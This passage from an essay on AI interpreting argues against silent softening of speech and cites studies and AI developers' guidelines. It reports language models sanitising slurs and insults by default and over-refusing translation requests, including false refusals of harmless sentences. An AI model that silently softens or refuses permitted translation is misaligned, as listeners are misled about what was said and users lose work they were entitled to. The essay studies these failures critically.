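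A deployer might answer the fourth premise by saying that users have accepted how the product works. If a phone app advertises that it removes swearing and both people know this, neither will take a clean sentence as proof that the other spoke politely. The change is then no longer silent, at least in general terms, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Whatever the exact conditions for valid consent, even a loose standard rules out much of what deployers might rely on.

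An interpreted conversation affects at least two people, and often only one of them has seen the settings or the terms of use. The dying patient didn't choose the hospital's interpreter. The doctor may have clicked through a notice that the output could be inaccurate, like Apple's footnote about AirPods. That prepares him for mistakes, but gives him no reason to suspect that the system will deliberately soften all the bad news he gives.

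The most sympathetic objection is that a kind change does no harm. Being told "You are dying" is brutal, and some patients would rather not hear it. Blackhall and colleagues (1995), in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, surveyed 800 people aged 65 or over in Los Angeles. Only 48% of the Mexican Americans and 35% of the Korean Americans thought that a doctor should tell a patient about a terminal prognosis, compared with 69% of the European Americans. An interpreter who softened the news might be doing what the patient would have asked the doctor to do.

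These figures support asking patients what they want to know more than they support softening what doctors say. Nearly half of the Mexican Americans in the survey favoured telling the patient, so an interpreter who guessed from a patient's background would often be wrong. About three in ten of the European Americans did not favour it, yet no interpreter would soften an English-speaking patient's prognosis. The doctor can ask the patient how much she wants to hear, or whether she would like him to speak to her family. If he then decides to say "You are seriously ill," a faithful interpreter will say exactly that. The doctor will be responsible for the choice and any deception in it, and he will know what the patient has and has not heard.

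A well-meant change also does harm that the person making it can't see. The patient loses time she could have used to call her brother, and she may consent to treatment she would have refused. More generally, once patients and doctors learn that an interpreter softens bad news, they have reason to doubt its good news too.

A silent change may still be justified in some cases. At a military checkpoint, a frightened driver mutters an insult at an armed soldier, and the interpreter leaves it out because she thinks the soldier might shoot. She has deceived the soldier, but most people would say she was right to, because the danger was immediate and no honest alternative would have kept the driver safe. Neither reason applies at the hospital, since the doctor is standing beside the bed and could choose gentler words himself.

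### Lying, misleading, carelessness and honest error

The patient could hear the same wrong sentence for several reasons, which call for different responses. Suppose first that a human interpreter has softened the prognosis on purpose. The patient looks at the doctor's face and asks the interpreter, "Did he say I'm dying?" If the interpreter answers "No," she is lying, because she is saying in her own voice something she knows is false.

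Before that question, her conduct is harder to classify. "You are seriously ill" is true, and she never said aloud that these were the doctor's words. Philosophers who reserve the word "lie" for explicit statements would say that she misled the patient but didn't lie. The distinction may not matter much. In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), the philosopher Jennifer Saul imagines a dying woman who asks whether her son is well. Her doctor knows that the son has been killed, but replies truthfully that he saw him yesterday and that he was happy and healthy. Saul argues that misleading someone in this way is usually no better than lying to them. This seems right for interpreting, where the listener is even less likely than usual to notice that someone has chosen the words carefully.

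In cases of carelessness, nobody intends the patient to believe anything false. A hospital might test its AI interpreter at the reception desk, find that it handles appointments well, and then move it to the cancer ward without testing it on any prognoses. The hospital would still be claiming that the interpreter's output is what the speaker said, without good reason to trust the system with such conversations.

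An error is honest if it happens despite reasonable care. If a trolley rattles past and the speech recogniser mistakes "You're dying" for "You're trying," the patient hears a puzzling remark about her efforts. The developer has not deceived her. But if it later discovers the error and leaves it uncorrected, it knowingly prolongs her false belief. The duty to correct mistakes, which court interpreters already have, is therefore partly a duty of honesty.

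A recording would show that the patient heard something different from what the doctor said, but not why. To tell whether the change was deliberate, an investigator would need the deployer's instructions, the developer's test results and enough recordings to see whether the errors mostly go in one direction. Accidental errors should make some prognoses sound worse than they are, while habitual softening would make nearly all of them sound better.

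### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. It has no chapter on interpreting, so we have to infer its implications from more general rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the newest version on October 29, 2026, reorganised around five values. The foundation is "faithfulness to human intent," by which OpenAI means faithfulness to what the people directing the model want. This differs from the fidelity that interpreters' codes require. If a hospital wants calm conversations and a patient is furious, faithfulness to the hospital's intent favours softening her words, which fidelity to the patient forbids.

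The other values mostly count against silent changes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that softens a sentence and presents the result as a translation is not truthful about what it does. Another value, care, includes following relevant professional norms, which for an interpreter presumably include the ban on altering the message.

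The new Spec also addresses changes made out of kindness, though not in connection with translation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants." The Spec's reason is that this puts the model's judgement in place of the person's. In OpenAI's example, a user might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but should not treat the regret it predicts as a decision the user has already made. By the same reasoning, an AI interpreter could ask the doctor whether he wants to rephrase "You are dying," but could not rephrase it for him. The comparison isn't perfect, because an email can wait, whereas the interpreter would have to hold back a sentence in a live conversation while it asked.

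The Spec allows a model to translate sensitive text that the user provides, so a model shouldn't refuse to translate a threatening letter merely because it contains threats. But the Spec gives little guidance on whether the model may soften the threats, and it is unclear whether overheard speech counts as something the user has provided. If the doctor is the user, the patient's voice reaches the model only because the doctor's microphone picks it up.

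In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) gave quoted text, images and audio no authority over the model, so that instructions hidden in them would not take control of it. Mowshowitz finds this chain of command fundamentally unchanged in the new version. The rule is sensible for an interpreter. If the patient says "Forget everything I just told you," the model should translate the sentence, not obey it. But the rule covers only whether the model should follow the patient's words, not how closely it should translate them.

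The Spec's treatment of hidden instructions matters more to the patient. It forbids a model to follow instructions quietly in a way that misleads the user, but makes an exception for confidential instructions. A hospital that wanted courteous renderings could call its instruction confidential, and the exception might then apply where the doctor and patient most need to know about the instruction. The rule also protects only "the user," which may not include the patient.

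In the 2025 edition, OpenAI acknowledged that users may not know a developer's instructions and may have different goals from the developer. It still gave developers broad latitude, reasoning that those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will do worse in an open market. That argument is weak for interpreting, because the hospital buys the product and the patient can't tell that it has softened her words, so no customer leaves over it.

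OpenAI commits to being open about the important rules behind a model's behaviour in its own consumer products, but only encourages outside developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) state that ChatGPT's voice mode has been able to translate a whole conversation since June 2025. A patient whose doctor used ChatGPT as an interpreter would therefore have a stronger promise of openness than one whose hospital had built an app on an OpenAI model.

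Even a clear rule would not guarantee faithful renderings. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Spec consists of defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it published in January 2026 for its Claude models. Its honesty norms apply to sincere assertions, which are claims Claude makes in its own voice, but not to performances that both sides understand as such, like a persuasive essay a user asked for. Translating a patient's lie about smoking would not be a sincere assertion by Claude, so under the constitution, as under the interpreters' codes, relaying a lie is not lying.

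On its own, this distinction could let Claude change the doctor's words without breaking the rule, because if a faithful rendering isn't Claude's own assertion, an altered one might not be either. Two other parts of the constitution rule out most such changes. Claude should not create false impressions by any means, including selective emphasis and misleading framing, and it should not tell even white lies, such as pretending to like a present. Translating "You are dying" as "You are seriously ill" creates a false impression for the same kind of reason that people tell white lies.

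The constitution also mentions translation. It uses "principals" to mean the people whose instructions Claude follows, which differs from Goffman's sense. When Claude translates for someone, that person is a principal and the other party to the conversation is not. A patient can therefore be the principal of her own words, in Goffman's sense, without being one of Claude's principals. Claude doesn't have to represent the other party's interests, but it should still be honest and considerate towards them. This protects the patient more than a rule against misleading "the user" would, because it applies regardless of who opened or paid for the app.

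Honesty and consideration can conflict when the message is painful, and *Claude's Constitution* leaves much of the weighing to Claude. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, which often fail to anticipate situations. But they accept that rules work better when errors are "severe enough that predictability and evaluability become critical," or when flexibility would invite manipulation. Both conditions hold in the hospital. A softened prognosis can deprive a patient of the chance to make her last decisions for herself, and the deployer may have its own reasons for wanting calmer conversations. By the constitution's own reasoning, live interpreting is a good candidate for a fixed rule against changing a message without saying so, even in a model that relies on judgement for most other things.

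## Softening: insults, politeness and tone

Suppose the patient who stopped taking her tablets says of the doctor who ignored her, *Su colega es un cabrón*. *Cabrón* literally means a large billy goat, but as an insult it is about as strong as the English "bastard". An interpreter could translate the sentence in at least three ways.

| Rendering | What the doctor would probably think |
|---|---|
| **Literal:** "Your colleague is a billy goat." | She is joking, or the system has made a mistake. |
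| **Equivalent:** "Your colleague is a bastard." | She is furious with his colleague and may complain. |
| **Softened:** "Your colleague wasn't very kind." | She was a little disappointed in his colleague. |

### Equal effect

The equivalent rendering is the faithful one, because it gives the doctor the same impression that the Spanish would give a Spanish-speaking doctor. Sandra Hale, a court interpreter and researcher, uses this standard of accuracy in *The Discourse of Court Interpreting* (2004). Angermeyer (2005) quotes her definition in *Forensic Ling/Discourse*, a review of the book: the listener should perceive the message and its author as nearly as possible the way someone hearing the original would.

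By this standard, a rendering softens the source if it makes the speaker seem milder, politer or calmer than she would if the listener understood the source language, even though closer wording was available. Legitimate adaptation also changes the words, but it gives the listener much the same impression of her as the original would.

A faithful translation can look milder on paper than the original. The French insult *con* was originally an obscene word for the female genitals, but in everyday speech it often means little more than "idiot", so a literal English translation would be far more offensive. Politeness also varies between languages. In *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research*, Hale notes that Spanish speakers rarely say "please" and that *señor* is more common and less deferential than "sir". An interpreter might have to add a "please" to stop an ordinary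 Spanish request from sounding rude in English, and leave out some "sirs" to stop a witness from sounding servile.

The right translation also depends on who is talking to whom. Mexican friends may call each other *cabrón* affectionately, and an interpreter who made that sound hostile would fail the same test. Equal effect means the doctor should understand how angry the patient is, but he doesn't have to be as offended as she would like.

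A softened rendering can keep the speaker's main point. Hale discusses an example from the researchers Mason and Stewart, in which a daughter interprets for her Italian-speaking father. He tells her to call the other man an idiot, and she says, "My father won't accept your offer." He is rejecting the offer, but he also wants to insult the man, and he scolds her for leaving out the insult.

### How tone affects a jury

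Experiments with mock jurors show that small changes in style can alter what listeners think of a speaker. In the best-known early work, the anthropologist William O'Barr and his colleagues gave mock jurors versions of the same English testimony that differed in style but not in facts. Some versions contained many hesitations, fillers and hedges, which are phrases such as "I think" or "sort of" that weaken a statement. The jurors found the witnesses in those versions less credible, competent and intelligent.

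The linguist Susan Berk-Seligson studied whether interpreters introduce such differences by observing American courts for seven months and recording 114 hours of proceedings. She reports in *The Bilingual Courtroom* that interpreters sometimes made testimony or questions harsher than the original and sometimes made them softer, mostly without realising it. When one defendant said in Spanish, "It's a small house," the interpreter made the plain answer sound hesitant by saying, "Well, it's a small house."

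She then tested the effect of politeness. Mock jurors heard a witness testify in Spanish, followed by an English interpretation that either kept or left out the witness's polite forms of address. Hale reports that jurors who heard the polite version rated the witness as more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy. Among jurors who understood Spanish, politeness improved only the ratings for competence and intelligence. These jurors could hear that the interpreter was leaving something out, so they may have been judging the interpreter's competence and not the witness's. *The impact of politeness in witness testimony* (Berk-Seligson, 2002) concludes that interpreters can influence what jurors think of a witness by changing how polite the witness sounds.

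Court interpreters can also make a witness sound more polite than they were. Course material from the Open University gives the example of a witness who says "No" and an interpreter who says "No, sir." The jury then attributes the interpreter's politeness to the witness.

Berk-Seligson tested hedges in the same way. The Spanish testimony contained many hedges, which one interpretation kept and the other removed. Jurors thought significantly less of the witness when the interpreter kept them, although jurors who spoke Spanish showed no difference. An interpreter who drops "I think" and "maybe" therefore makes the witness look better, but jurors need those words to judge how sure she is.

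Hedges may also affect verdicts. For *Well…ah…* (2000), Hosch, Mendoza and colleagues ran an experiment with Hispanic jurors in which a prosecution witness testified either in English or in Spanish through an interpreter. Among jurors who heard the interpreter, 47% convicted the defendant when the testimony had no hedges or hesitations, and 34% did when it had them. The size of the effect depended on the juror's dominant language, so the 13-point gap may not apply to juries in general. Still, an interpreter who removed this witness's hedges and hesitations would have made the defendant more likely to be convicted.

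Hale studied the whole style of testimony instead of one feature at a time. She first compared 1,379 answers from 17 Australian court cases with their English interpretations. The interpreters added hesitations and grammatical errors but removed many repetitions, fillers and hedges. Some consistently made witnesses sound more confident, some less confident, and others varied. Her earlier article, *How faithfully do court interpreters render the style of non-English speaking witnesses* (2002), found that interpreters tended to convey the content of answers accurately but constantly altered their style.

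For her experiment, Hale took testimony from four witnesses and prepared four versions:

- the original Spanish, which Spanish speakers rated
- the English that the court interpreter had actually spoken
- a polished English version without hedges, hesitations and similar features
- an English version that copied the style of the Spanish as closely as possible

English speakers rated the three English versions. Witnesses scored highest for credibility, competence and intelligence in the polished version. In the version that copied the original style, they scored almost the same as in the Spanish. This is the most encouraging result for equal effect, because it suggests that interpreters can achieve it in practice. It would be more convincing with more witnesses and other languages, since the matching scores came from two different groups of people.

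*Defending Yourself Through Someone Else* describes an experiment with video testimony in which mock jurors' perceptions did not depend on whether a defendant spoke English or used an interpreter. Hosch and colleagues also found that the language of testimony made no difference to verdicts. Neither finding shows that jurors ignore changes in style, because both concern the use of an interpreter, and a faithful interpreter should make little difference.

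### Should an interpreter copy a bad impression?

Angermeyer objects to Hale's conclusion that interpreters should reproduce a witness's style. Jurors who think less of hesitant speakers may be relying on stereotypes about class and education, which are poor evidence of whether a witness is telling the truth. He argues that an interpreter who imitates the witness's accent and grammatical mistakes helps the jury discriminate against her. Such imitation would also require unrealistic skill, since no English dialect has exactly the same associations as a given Spanish one.

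A court interpreter need not reproduce a speaker's accent or grammatical mistakes. A regional accent gives the jury no information about what happened, and any English accent the interpreter chose would prompt prejudices of its own. Hedges should be kept, because "I think it was him" and "It was him" are different claims. Hesitations are harder to handle, since they can show doubt or merely nerves. An interpreter who removes them has to guess which, and the jury can no longer judge for itself. A sensible rule would be to keep whatever shows how certain, angry or polite the speaker is, without imitating accent or dialect.

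### Softened questions

Interpreters also soften what lawyers say to witnesses. In one recorded example, a lawyer said, "You made a report about this incident, did you not?" The interpreter asked in Spanish, "Did you make a report about this incident?" The lawyer was pressing the witness to admit something, and the interpreter turned this into an ordinary request for information. Hale studied 1,957 courtroom questions and found that interpreters left out tags such as "did you not" 52% of the time. Hale's *Interpreters' treatment of discourse markers in courtroom questions* reports that interpreters also mostly omitted or mistranslated words like "well" and "now", which lawyers use to challenge a witness or control the story.

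Some of these omissions are legitimate adaptations. When a lawyer uses a tag sarcastically, a Spanish tag can make the question sound sincere, so Hale recommends starting the Spanish question with *Así que* ("So") instead. A program that counted missing tags would treat this as an error, even though it keeps the force of the original.

Time pressure makes tone harder to preserve. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Specialised Experts in Court*, asked 50 Mandarin–English interpreters to work remotely on a simulated drug-trafficking trial. Two raters checked how well they conveyed features such as hedges, vulgar words and changes in politeness. Interpreters who waited for the speaker to pause did better than those who interpreted simultaneously. One simultaneous interpreter said that these features "happened in a split second". Live systems that translate while the speaker is still talking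 work under similar time pressure, although they don't necessarily share the human limits on attention that probably explain the result.

### What language models do to offensive text

Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, tested whether GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, softens offensive English without being asked to. They collected 599 expressions from dictionaries of slang and offensive language, including racist, homophobic and misogynistic slurs, and found 23,347 sentences from the web containing them. They asked the model to paraphrase each sentence three times, with no other instructions. Of the 70,041 responses, only 232 were outright refusals.

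Ten native English speakers with experience in linguistics labelled a sample of originals and paraphrases, without knowing which were which. They used a four-level scale of formal or polite, informal, derogatory and taboo. This produced labels for 2,269 sentences, with the following results.

| Level of the original | Paraphrases that stayed at the same level | Average change in level |
|---|---|---|
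| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.7 |

More than half of the taboo sentences became merely informal when paraphrased. For one that greeted someone with a homophobic slur, one paraphrase began "Hello, individual" and another "Hey there". A reader of the second would think the writer was being friendly.

Some of the pattern comes from the scale, because any change or labelling mistake can only move a taboo sentence down from the top and a polite sentence up from the bottom. But mistakes are unlikely to explain an average fall of 1.7 levels out of a possible three, and in a statistical test, downward changes outweighed upward ones. The figures are strong evidence that this model softened offensive language by default.

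Results on paraphrasing are weaker evidence about interpreting, because someone who asks for a paraphrase may welcome cleaner wording, whereas a translation is supposed to match its source. The model is also more than two years old.

Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller test that did involve translation. In *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, they used GPT-4o mini to translate Singlish, the English-based everyday speech of Singapore, into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. To keep its insults intact, they gave the model examples that people had checked for tone. Annotators then rated 200 translations for meaning and tone from 1 to 5. Chinese averaged 3.83 and Malay 4.09, close to the scores for human-approved reference translations. Tamil averaged only 2.49, and the annotators complained of softened insults, polite substitutes and emotional flatness.

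The model can't be the only reason for the poor Tamil result. Even the reference translations scored only 3.30, there were just two Tamil annotators, and some Singlish slang has no natural Tamil equivalent. Still, with the same kind of help, the model did well in two languages and badly in Tamil. A hospital that tested its interpreter on insults only in Chinese would learn little about how it handles them in Tamil.

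There is less evidence about the models of 2026. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) describes tests of hate speech detection in which five models first translated Urdu posts into English. The researchers told the models to preserve the posts' tone and intensity and "not soften or sanitise" them. They evidently thought softening was a risk worth warning against, but the instruction doesn't show how often it happens. Newer models follow instructions better, which should help deployers equally whether they ask for insults to be kept or made polite.

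### The likely cause

Ferrara and colleagues attribute the softening to safety training. Developers commonly ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. People seldom prefer an answer that contains a slur, so the model learns to avoid slurs. This is reasonable when the model is writing its own answer, but when it is translating, the listener may need to know that the speaker used a slur. Training that penalises the word wherever it appears won't teach a model to distinguish the two cases.

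This explanation is plausible, but Ferrara and colleagues did not compare GPT-4o-mini with a version that had no safety training. Models could also learn to soften language from the translations in their training data. Film subtitles, for example, often tone down swearing, and a model trained on them would do the same even if no developer had trained it to be polite.

### Refusing to translate

Sometimes a model refuses to translate offensive text at all. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) notes that language models often refuse to translate unsafe content, while conventional services such as Google's usually translate it, so the researchers sent all their unsafe examples to Google. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, refused some requests to translate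 internet users' posts and comments.

Refusals can be hard to predict. *MultiSlav* (Kot, Koszowski and colleagues, 2025) compared systems that translate between English and four Slavic languages. GPT-3.5 returned 109 empty responses, or 0.55% of the total, and Google's PaLM-2 returned 23. All involved subjects such as racial stereotypes, sex, drugs, killing or explosives. The English sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated correctly into Polish but triggered a content filter when the target language was Czech. The sentence contains no insult and could easily appear in a news report.

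These tests date from March 2024, and both models are now obsolete. But models have continued to refuse requests because of the wording of the input, whatever the user wants to do with it. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nine models refused between 3% and 32% of requests to make hate speech less hateful. The offensive words in the requests triggered the refusals, even though the user was trying to remove them.

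Training a model specifically for translation can fix much of this. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta used Llama 3.1 8B to translate toxic posts from 17 languages into English, then trained the same model further on translation examples. Refusals fell in every language. People checked a sample of posts that the original model had apparently refused and found that the retrained model had translated all of them.

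A translation may still be too mild. The Meta team ran the English translations through a program that detects toxic language. With the retrained model, detection improved for 11 of the 17 languages, but it could get worse for languages with little training data. The translations may have lost some of the toxicity or simply been poor. Developers need to test for softening separately, because a system that translates every insult politely can still pass a test for refusals.

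In a live conversation, the harm from a refusal depends on whether anyone notices it. If a patient says her husband has threatened to burn down the house and the system returns nothing, the doctor may think she has stopped talking. A clear message that the system could not translate her last sentence would let him ask again or call a human interpreter. A developer could also have the system send the sentence to a conventional translation program, which would add a short delay.

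### Toxicity removal in speech translators

Translation systems sometimes add offensive words that aren't in the source, so developers have good reason to check for them. Meta's Seamless speech translators, released in 2023, look for toxic words in each translation and, if they find any, check the source. If the source appears clean, the system translates again with those words forbidden. If the source is toxic too, it leaves the translation alone.

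This design is meant to remove invented insults while keeping genuine ones, but it can fail if the check on the source misses an insult. If *cabrón* were missing from the Spanish list of toxic words but "bastard" were on the English list, the system would treat "bastard" as invented and replace a correct translation with a milder one. The risk is greatest for regional slang and for languages with short or outdated word lists.

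Developers also tend to test whether systems add toxicity, but not whether they remove it. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes Meta's newer translation models, defines added toxicity as an increase in toxicity between source and translation. Evaluators flagged it in fewer than 1.5% of translations, and the report concludes that the systems reliably preserve the toxicity of their sources. But the test sentences were all non-toxic, so the result shows that the systems seldom add toxicity and can't show whether they preserve it. A test for softening would need sources that contain insults, and would count decreases in toxicity as errors.

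*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that current methods for removing toxic language can also suppress legitimate dialect and speech about identity. For example, if a man calls himself queer, an AI interpreter might replace the word with another. The survey calls for tests of what these methods preserve as well as what they remove.

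### Masked swearing in captions

Captioning programs often hide swear words by default. Microsoft's speech recognition service for developers replaces them with asterisks unless the developer chooses to delete them or show them in full. YouTube's automatic captions, by default, replace potentially inappropriate words with a blank in square brackets. Google's speech recognition service for developers shows swear words unless the developer turns on a filter, which hides all but the first letter.

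Replacing a swear word with asterisks lets readers see that the transcript was changed. Someone who reads "those **** pills" knows that the speaker swore and can usually guess how angry she was. Substituting a milder word, as in "those awful pills", or deleting the swear word hides the change, because the result looks like an exact transcript. If a company must keep swear words off the screen, asterisks are the most honest way to do it.

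They still deny deaf people information that hearing people in the same room receive. At a disciplinary hearing about racist language, it matters whether the hidden word was a slur or a common obscenity. The FCC's 2014 quality rules for television captions require them to match the spoken words, and allow paraphrasing only where time is short. A similar default would suit live captions. Readers who dislike swearing could turn on the mask, and a teacher could do so for a class of young children.

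### Tone in the synthetic voice

A system can translate every word correctly and still soften what the speaker said through its tone of voice. "I'm fine" means something different in a shaking voice than in a cheerful one. "Wonderful, another form to fill in" is a complaint, but in a pleasant synthetic voice it may sound like enthusiasm. An interpreting system that uses one even voice softens every speaker this way, and some call-centre products do it deliberately to make angry callers sound calmer to staff.

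Evidence from human interpreting suggests that even a verbatim translation can soften how a speaker comes across. *Mock jurors’ perceptions of children testifying via a language interpreter* reports two studies, with 302 English-speaking and 464 Spanish-speaking participants, who listened to mock investigative interviews with a 7-year-old and a 14-year-old. Half heard the interviews through an interpreter who translated verbatim. They rated the young witnesses as calmer and more comfortable with the interviewer than did participants who heard the interviews directly. A likely explanation is that they listened mainly to the interpreter's composed voice instead of the child's. An investigator who makes the same mistake may not notice that a child is frightened.

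Some developers try to preserve the speaker's tone in translation. One of the Seamless models was designed to keep vocal style, speaking rate and pauses, and Google advertises a similar ability for its current translator. Where a system can't do this, it could let the listener hear the original voice for a moment before the translation starts, as radio programmes do with foreign speakers. It could also display a note such as "raised voice". Such notes should describe the sound rather than guess at the speaker's feelings, as "angry" would, because a wrong guess would do more damage than a flat voice.

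### The case for softening

The strongest reason to soften insults is that they escalate conflicts. People say things in anger that they regret a second later, and without an interpreter, a listener who doesn't know the language might never have understood them. An interpreter that repeats an insult clearly and calmly can make it sound more deliberate than it was. Two neighbours arguing about a fence might settle the matter sooner if neither heard exactly what the other had called him.

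The neighbours might also settle their dispute on false terms. If the interpreter softens one neighbour's threats into mild irritation, the other won't know that he should leave or call the police. He may reply casually, which will further enrage the first man, who believes he has just made a serious threat. An interpreter who wants to calm things down can ask the speaker whether he wants her to translate the insult. If he withdraws it, she can avoid inflaming the dispute without deceiving anyone.

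Distress is a better reason to give the listener some control. A refugee who wears an earbud all day might not want every slur shouted on the street translated in full. She could ask to hear "he used a racist insult" instead of the slur, which would still warn her that the speaker is hostile. If the earbud gave her a milder sentence in his voice, it would hide the danger from her.

Children need more protection, and parents and teachers already decide what language they hear. A classroom interpreter could reasonably replace an obscenity with a tone, as broadcasters do. But adults need to hear exactly what children say. If a boy tells a school nurse in crude words what somebody did to him, a system that substitutes polite words may make an assault sound like rough play. A setting meant to protect children from bad language should therefore change only what they hear.

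## Omission and condensation under time pressure

A simultaneous interpreter has to decide how much to hear before she starts talking. If she starts early, she has to guess how the sentence will end. Waiting longer delays the listener, and she may still be interpreting one sentence while the speaker says the next. Either way, the listener may miss something the speaker said.

### Waiting for the end of the sentence

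Languages put the decisive words in different places. Suppose a German-speaking patient tells her doctor, *Ich habe die Tabletten gegen den Bluthochdruck seit zwei Wochen nicht mehr genommen*. Word for word, this is "I have the tablets against the high-blood-pressure since two weeks no more taken", meaning "I haven't taken my blood-pressure tablets for two weeks." The English sentence needs the negation in its second word, but in the German, *nicht* is the eleventh word of thirteen and the main verb comes last.

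A simultaneous translation system needs a policy, a rule for when to wait and when to speak. The simplest is wait-k, which Ma, Huang and colleagues described in *STACL* (2019). The system listens to a fixed number of words, k, then produces one translated word for each further word it hears. If k is 3, it says "I" after *die* and "have" after *Tabletten*. When the patient reaches *nicht*, the doctor may already have heard "I have the tablets for high blood pressure".

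The system can still repair the sentence by adding "but I haven't taken them for two weeks". The doctor then learns the important fact, but he also hears that she has the tablets, which she never said. If the system drops the ending to keep up with her next sentence, he will probably think she is taking them.

The system needs a k of 11 to say "I haven't taken" without guessing. At two and a half words a second, that means waiting more than four seconds, and wait-k applies this delay to every sentence, even those that don't need it. Later systems often use adaptive policies, which wait longer when the meaning is still unclear.

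A skilled interpreter can also start a sentence that she can finish in several ways. On hearing *Bluthochdruck*, she can say "My blood-pressure tablets", pause, and then add "I haven't taken them for two weeks." The German translation company DeepL describes a similar method for its live captions. If an English speaker says "I found it", the best German translation is normally *Ich habe es gefunden*. DeepL prefers *Ich fand es* because, if the speaker goes on to say "frustrating", the program can just add *frustrierend*. Captions can also change after they appear, unlike words the doctor has already heard through an earbud, but frequent changes make them hard to follow.

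Human interpreters trail the speaker by two to five seconds on average, according to research that Sperber and colleagues cite. Google's newest translator averages 4.81 seconds, near the top of that range. A very long lag makes interpreters forget things and rush to catch up, but a very short one also causes errors because they have too little context. Napier's *Linguistic Coping Strategies* describes a study by Dennis Cokely in which sign language interpreters with a shorter lag made more omissions than those with a longer one, and more than twice as many errors overall. If a deployer cuts the delay to make conversation feel natural, the system may therefore lose more of what people say.

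### Gile's competing efforts

The best-known account of why trained interpreters leave things out comes from Daniel Gile, a French conference interpreter and researcher. He divides simultaneous interpreting into three "Efforts": listening and analysis (L), short-term memory (M) and speech production (P). Each takes some of the interpreter's limited attention, and coordinating them (C) takes more. Gile (1999), in *Testing the Effort Models’ tightrope hypothesis in simultaneous interpreting*, writes the total as:

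TotC = C(L) + C(M) + C(P) + C(C)

The plus signs are approximate, because the Efforts may share some resources. An interpreter has trouble when the total exceeds her capacity, or when one Effort takes attention that another needs. With the German sentence, she must remember the tablets, the blood pressure and the two weeks until she hears *nicht mehr genommen*. She may manage that and then miss the patient's next remark, so an omission can occur in an easy sentence because the one before it was hard.

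Gile's tightrope hypothesis is that interpreters work close to their limit most of the time, so even a small extra demand can cause an error. To test it, he asked ten professional conference interpreters to interpret the same recording from English into French twice in a row. The recording was a 100-second answer by George Fisher, then the new chief executive of Kodak, and contained only one technical term, which Gile translated for them in advance. He counted only flagrant errors and omissions, and had at least two other interpreters confirm them.

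Many of the mistakes were each made by only a few of the ten interpreters, which suggests that the passages weren't especially difficult. Some interpreters also made new mistakes the second time, in passages they had translated correctly minutes before. They evidently understood the words and knew the French for them, so a momentary lack of attention is the most likely explanation.

The specific errors are more worrying than the general result. Fisher said he didn't even know his new colleagues yet, but two of the ten interpreters had him saying that he did. Six left out "since I don't know", and two left out "I can speak loosely". Journalists could use these phrases to judge how much weight to put on his answer, and a listener would not have noticed they were missing, because the French made sense without them.

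Overload may not explain all of this. Gile could check the second attempts of five interpreters who had omitted "since I don't know", and three of them left it out again. They may have judged that the phrase didn't matter. In *On omission in simultaneous interpreting*, Pym used data from one of Gile's experiments to argue that interpreters may manage their attention according to the aims of the speech and the risk of losing each item. If he is right, interpreters leave some things out because they judge it safe to do so.

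Interpreters' reports fit Gile's account. In an experiment by Gumul, another interpreting researcher, 108 of 120 participants made at least one comment that matched some aspect of it. But in *The Effort Models*, Gile (2026) describes the models as a construct for teaching, and they are more useful for helping students understand their mistakes than for predicting how many they will make.

Unlike a human interpreter, software can keep a perfect recording of the last minute and doesn't get tired. But spoken output takes time, however fast the computer is. If the doctor talks quickly and the Spanish takes longer to say than the English, the translation falls further behind with each sentence. The system must then speak faster, condense, or leave something out. Training a model on recordings of human interpreters may also teach it to omit the kinds of things interpreters omit when overloaded.

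### Kinds of omission

In 1975 Henri Barik sorted interpreters' omissions into four types. In a skipping omission, the interpreter drops a single word. In a comprehension omission, she loses a longer passage because she didn't understand it, and in a delay omission, she loses one because she has fallen too far behind. In a compounding omission, she joins parts of different sentences and loses some of the material between them. If a patient says "The pills made me dizzy. I fell on Tuesday", the interpreter might say "The pills made me fall on Tuesday", which adds a cause that the patient didn't state.

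Barik's types describe the output and its probable cause, but not whether the interpreter knew she was omitting something. Jemina Napier studied this with ten interpreters of Australian Sign Language (Auslan). Each interpreted a recorded university lecture from English, then went through the recording with her and explained what had happened. In *Teaching interpreting students to identify omission potential* (2005), Napier counted an omission when the signing left out information from the lecture and this could alter the meaning. She identified five categories of omission, which have rough counterparts in software.

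| Napier's category | What the interpreter does | Possible counterpart in software |
|---|---|---|
| **Conscious strategic** | Decides that the message works better without the item | A setting removes every "uh-huh" |
| **Conscious intentional** | Doesn't understand the item or can't find an equivalent, so leaves it out | The system skips a dialect word it can't translate |
| **Conscious unintentional** | Holds the item back until she has more context, then forgets it | The system translates the last words but never speaks them |
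| **Conscious receptive** | Can't hear the item clearly | A noise filter removes a quiet remark |
| **Unconscious** | Doesn't notice that she has missed anything | A clause vanishes from a fluent translation without any warning |

According to the abstract of Napier's thesis, *Linguistic Coping Strategies of Sign Language Interpreters* (2001), interpreters made unconscious omissions most often, followed by conscious strategic ones. This ranking is approximate because the sample was small and interpreters reviewing their own mistakes have a reason to call them strategies. That bias would mean unconscious omissions were even more common than they appear. Interpreters can't correct or announce omissions they haven't noticed, so their honesty alone can't protect listeners from the most common kind.

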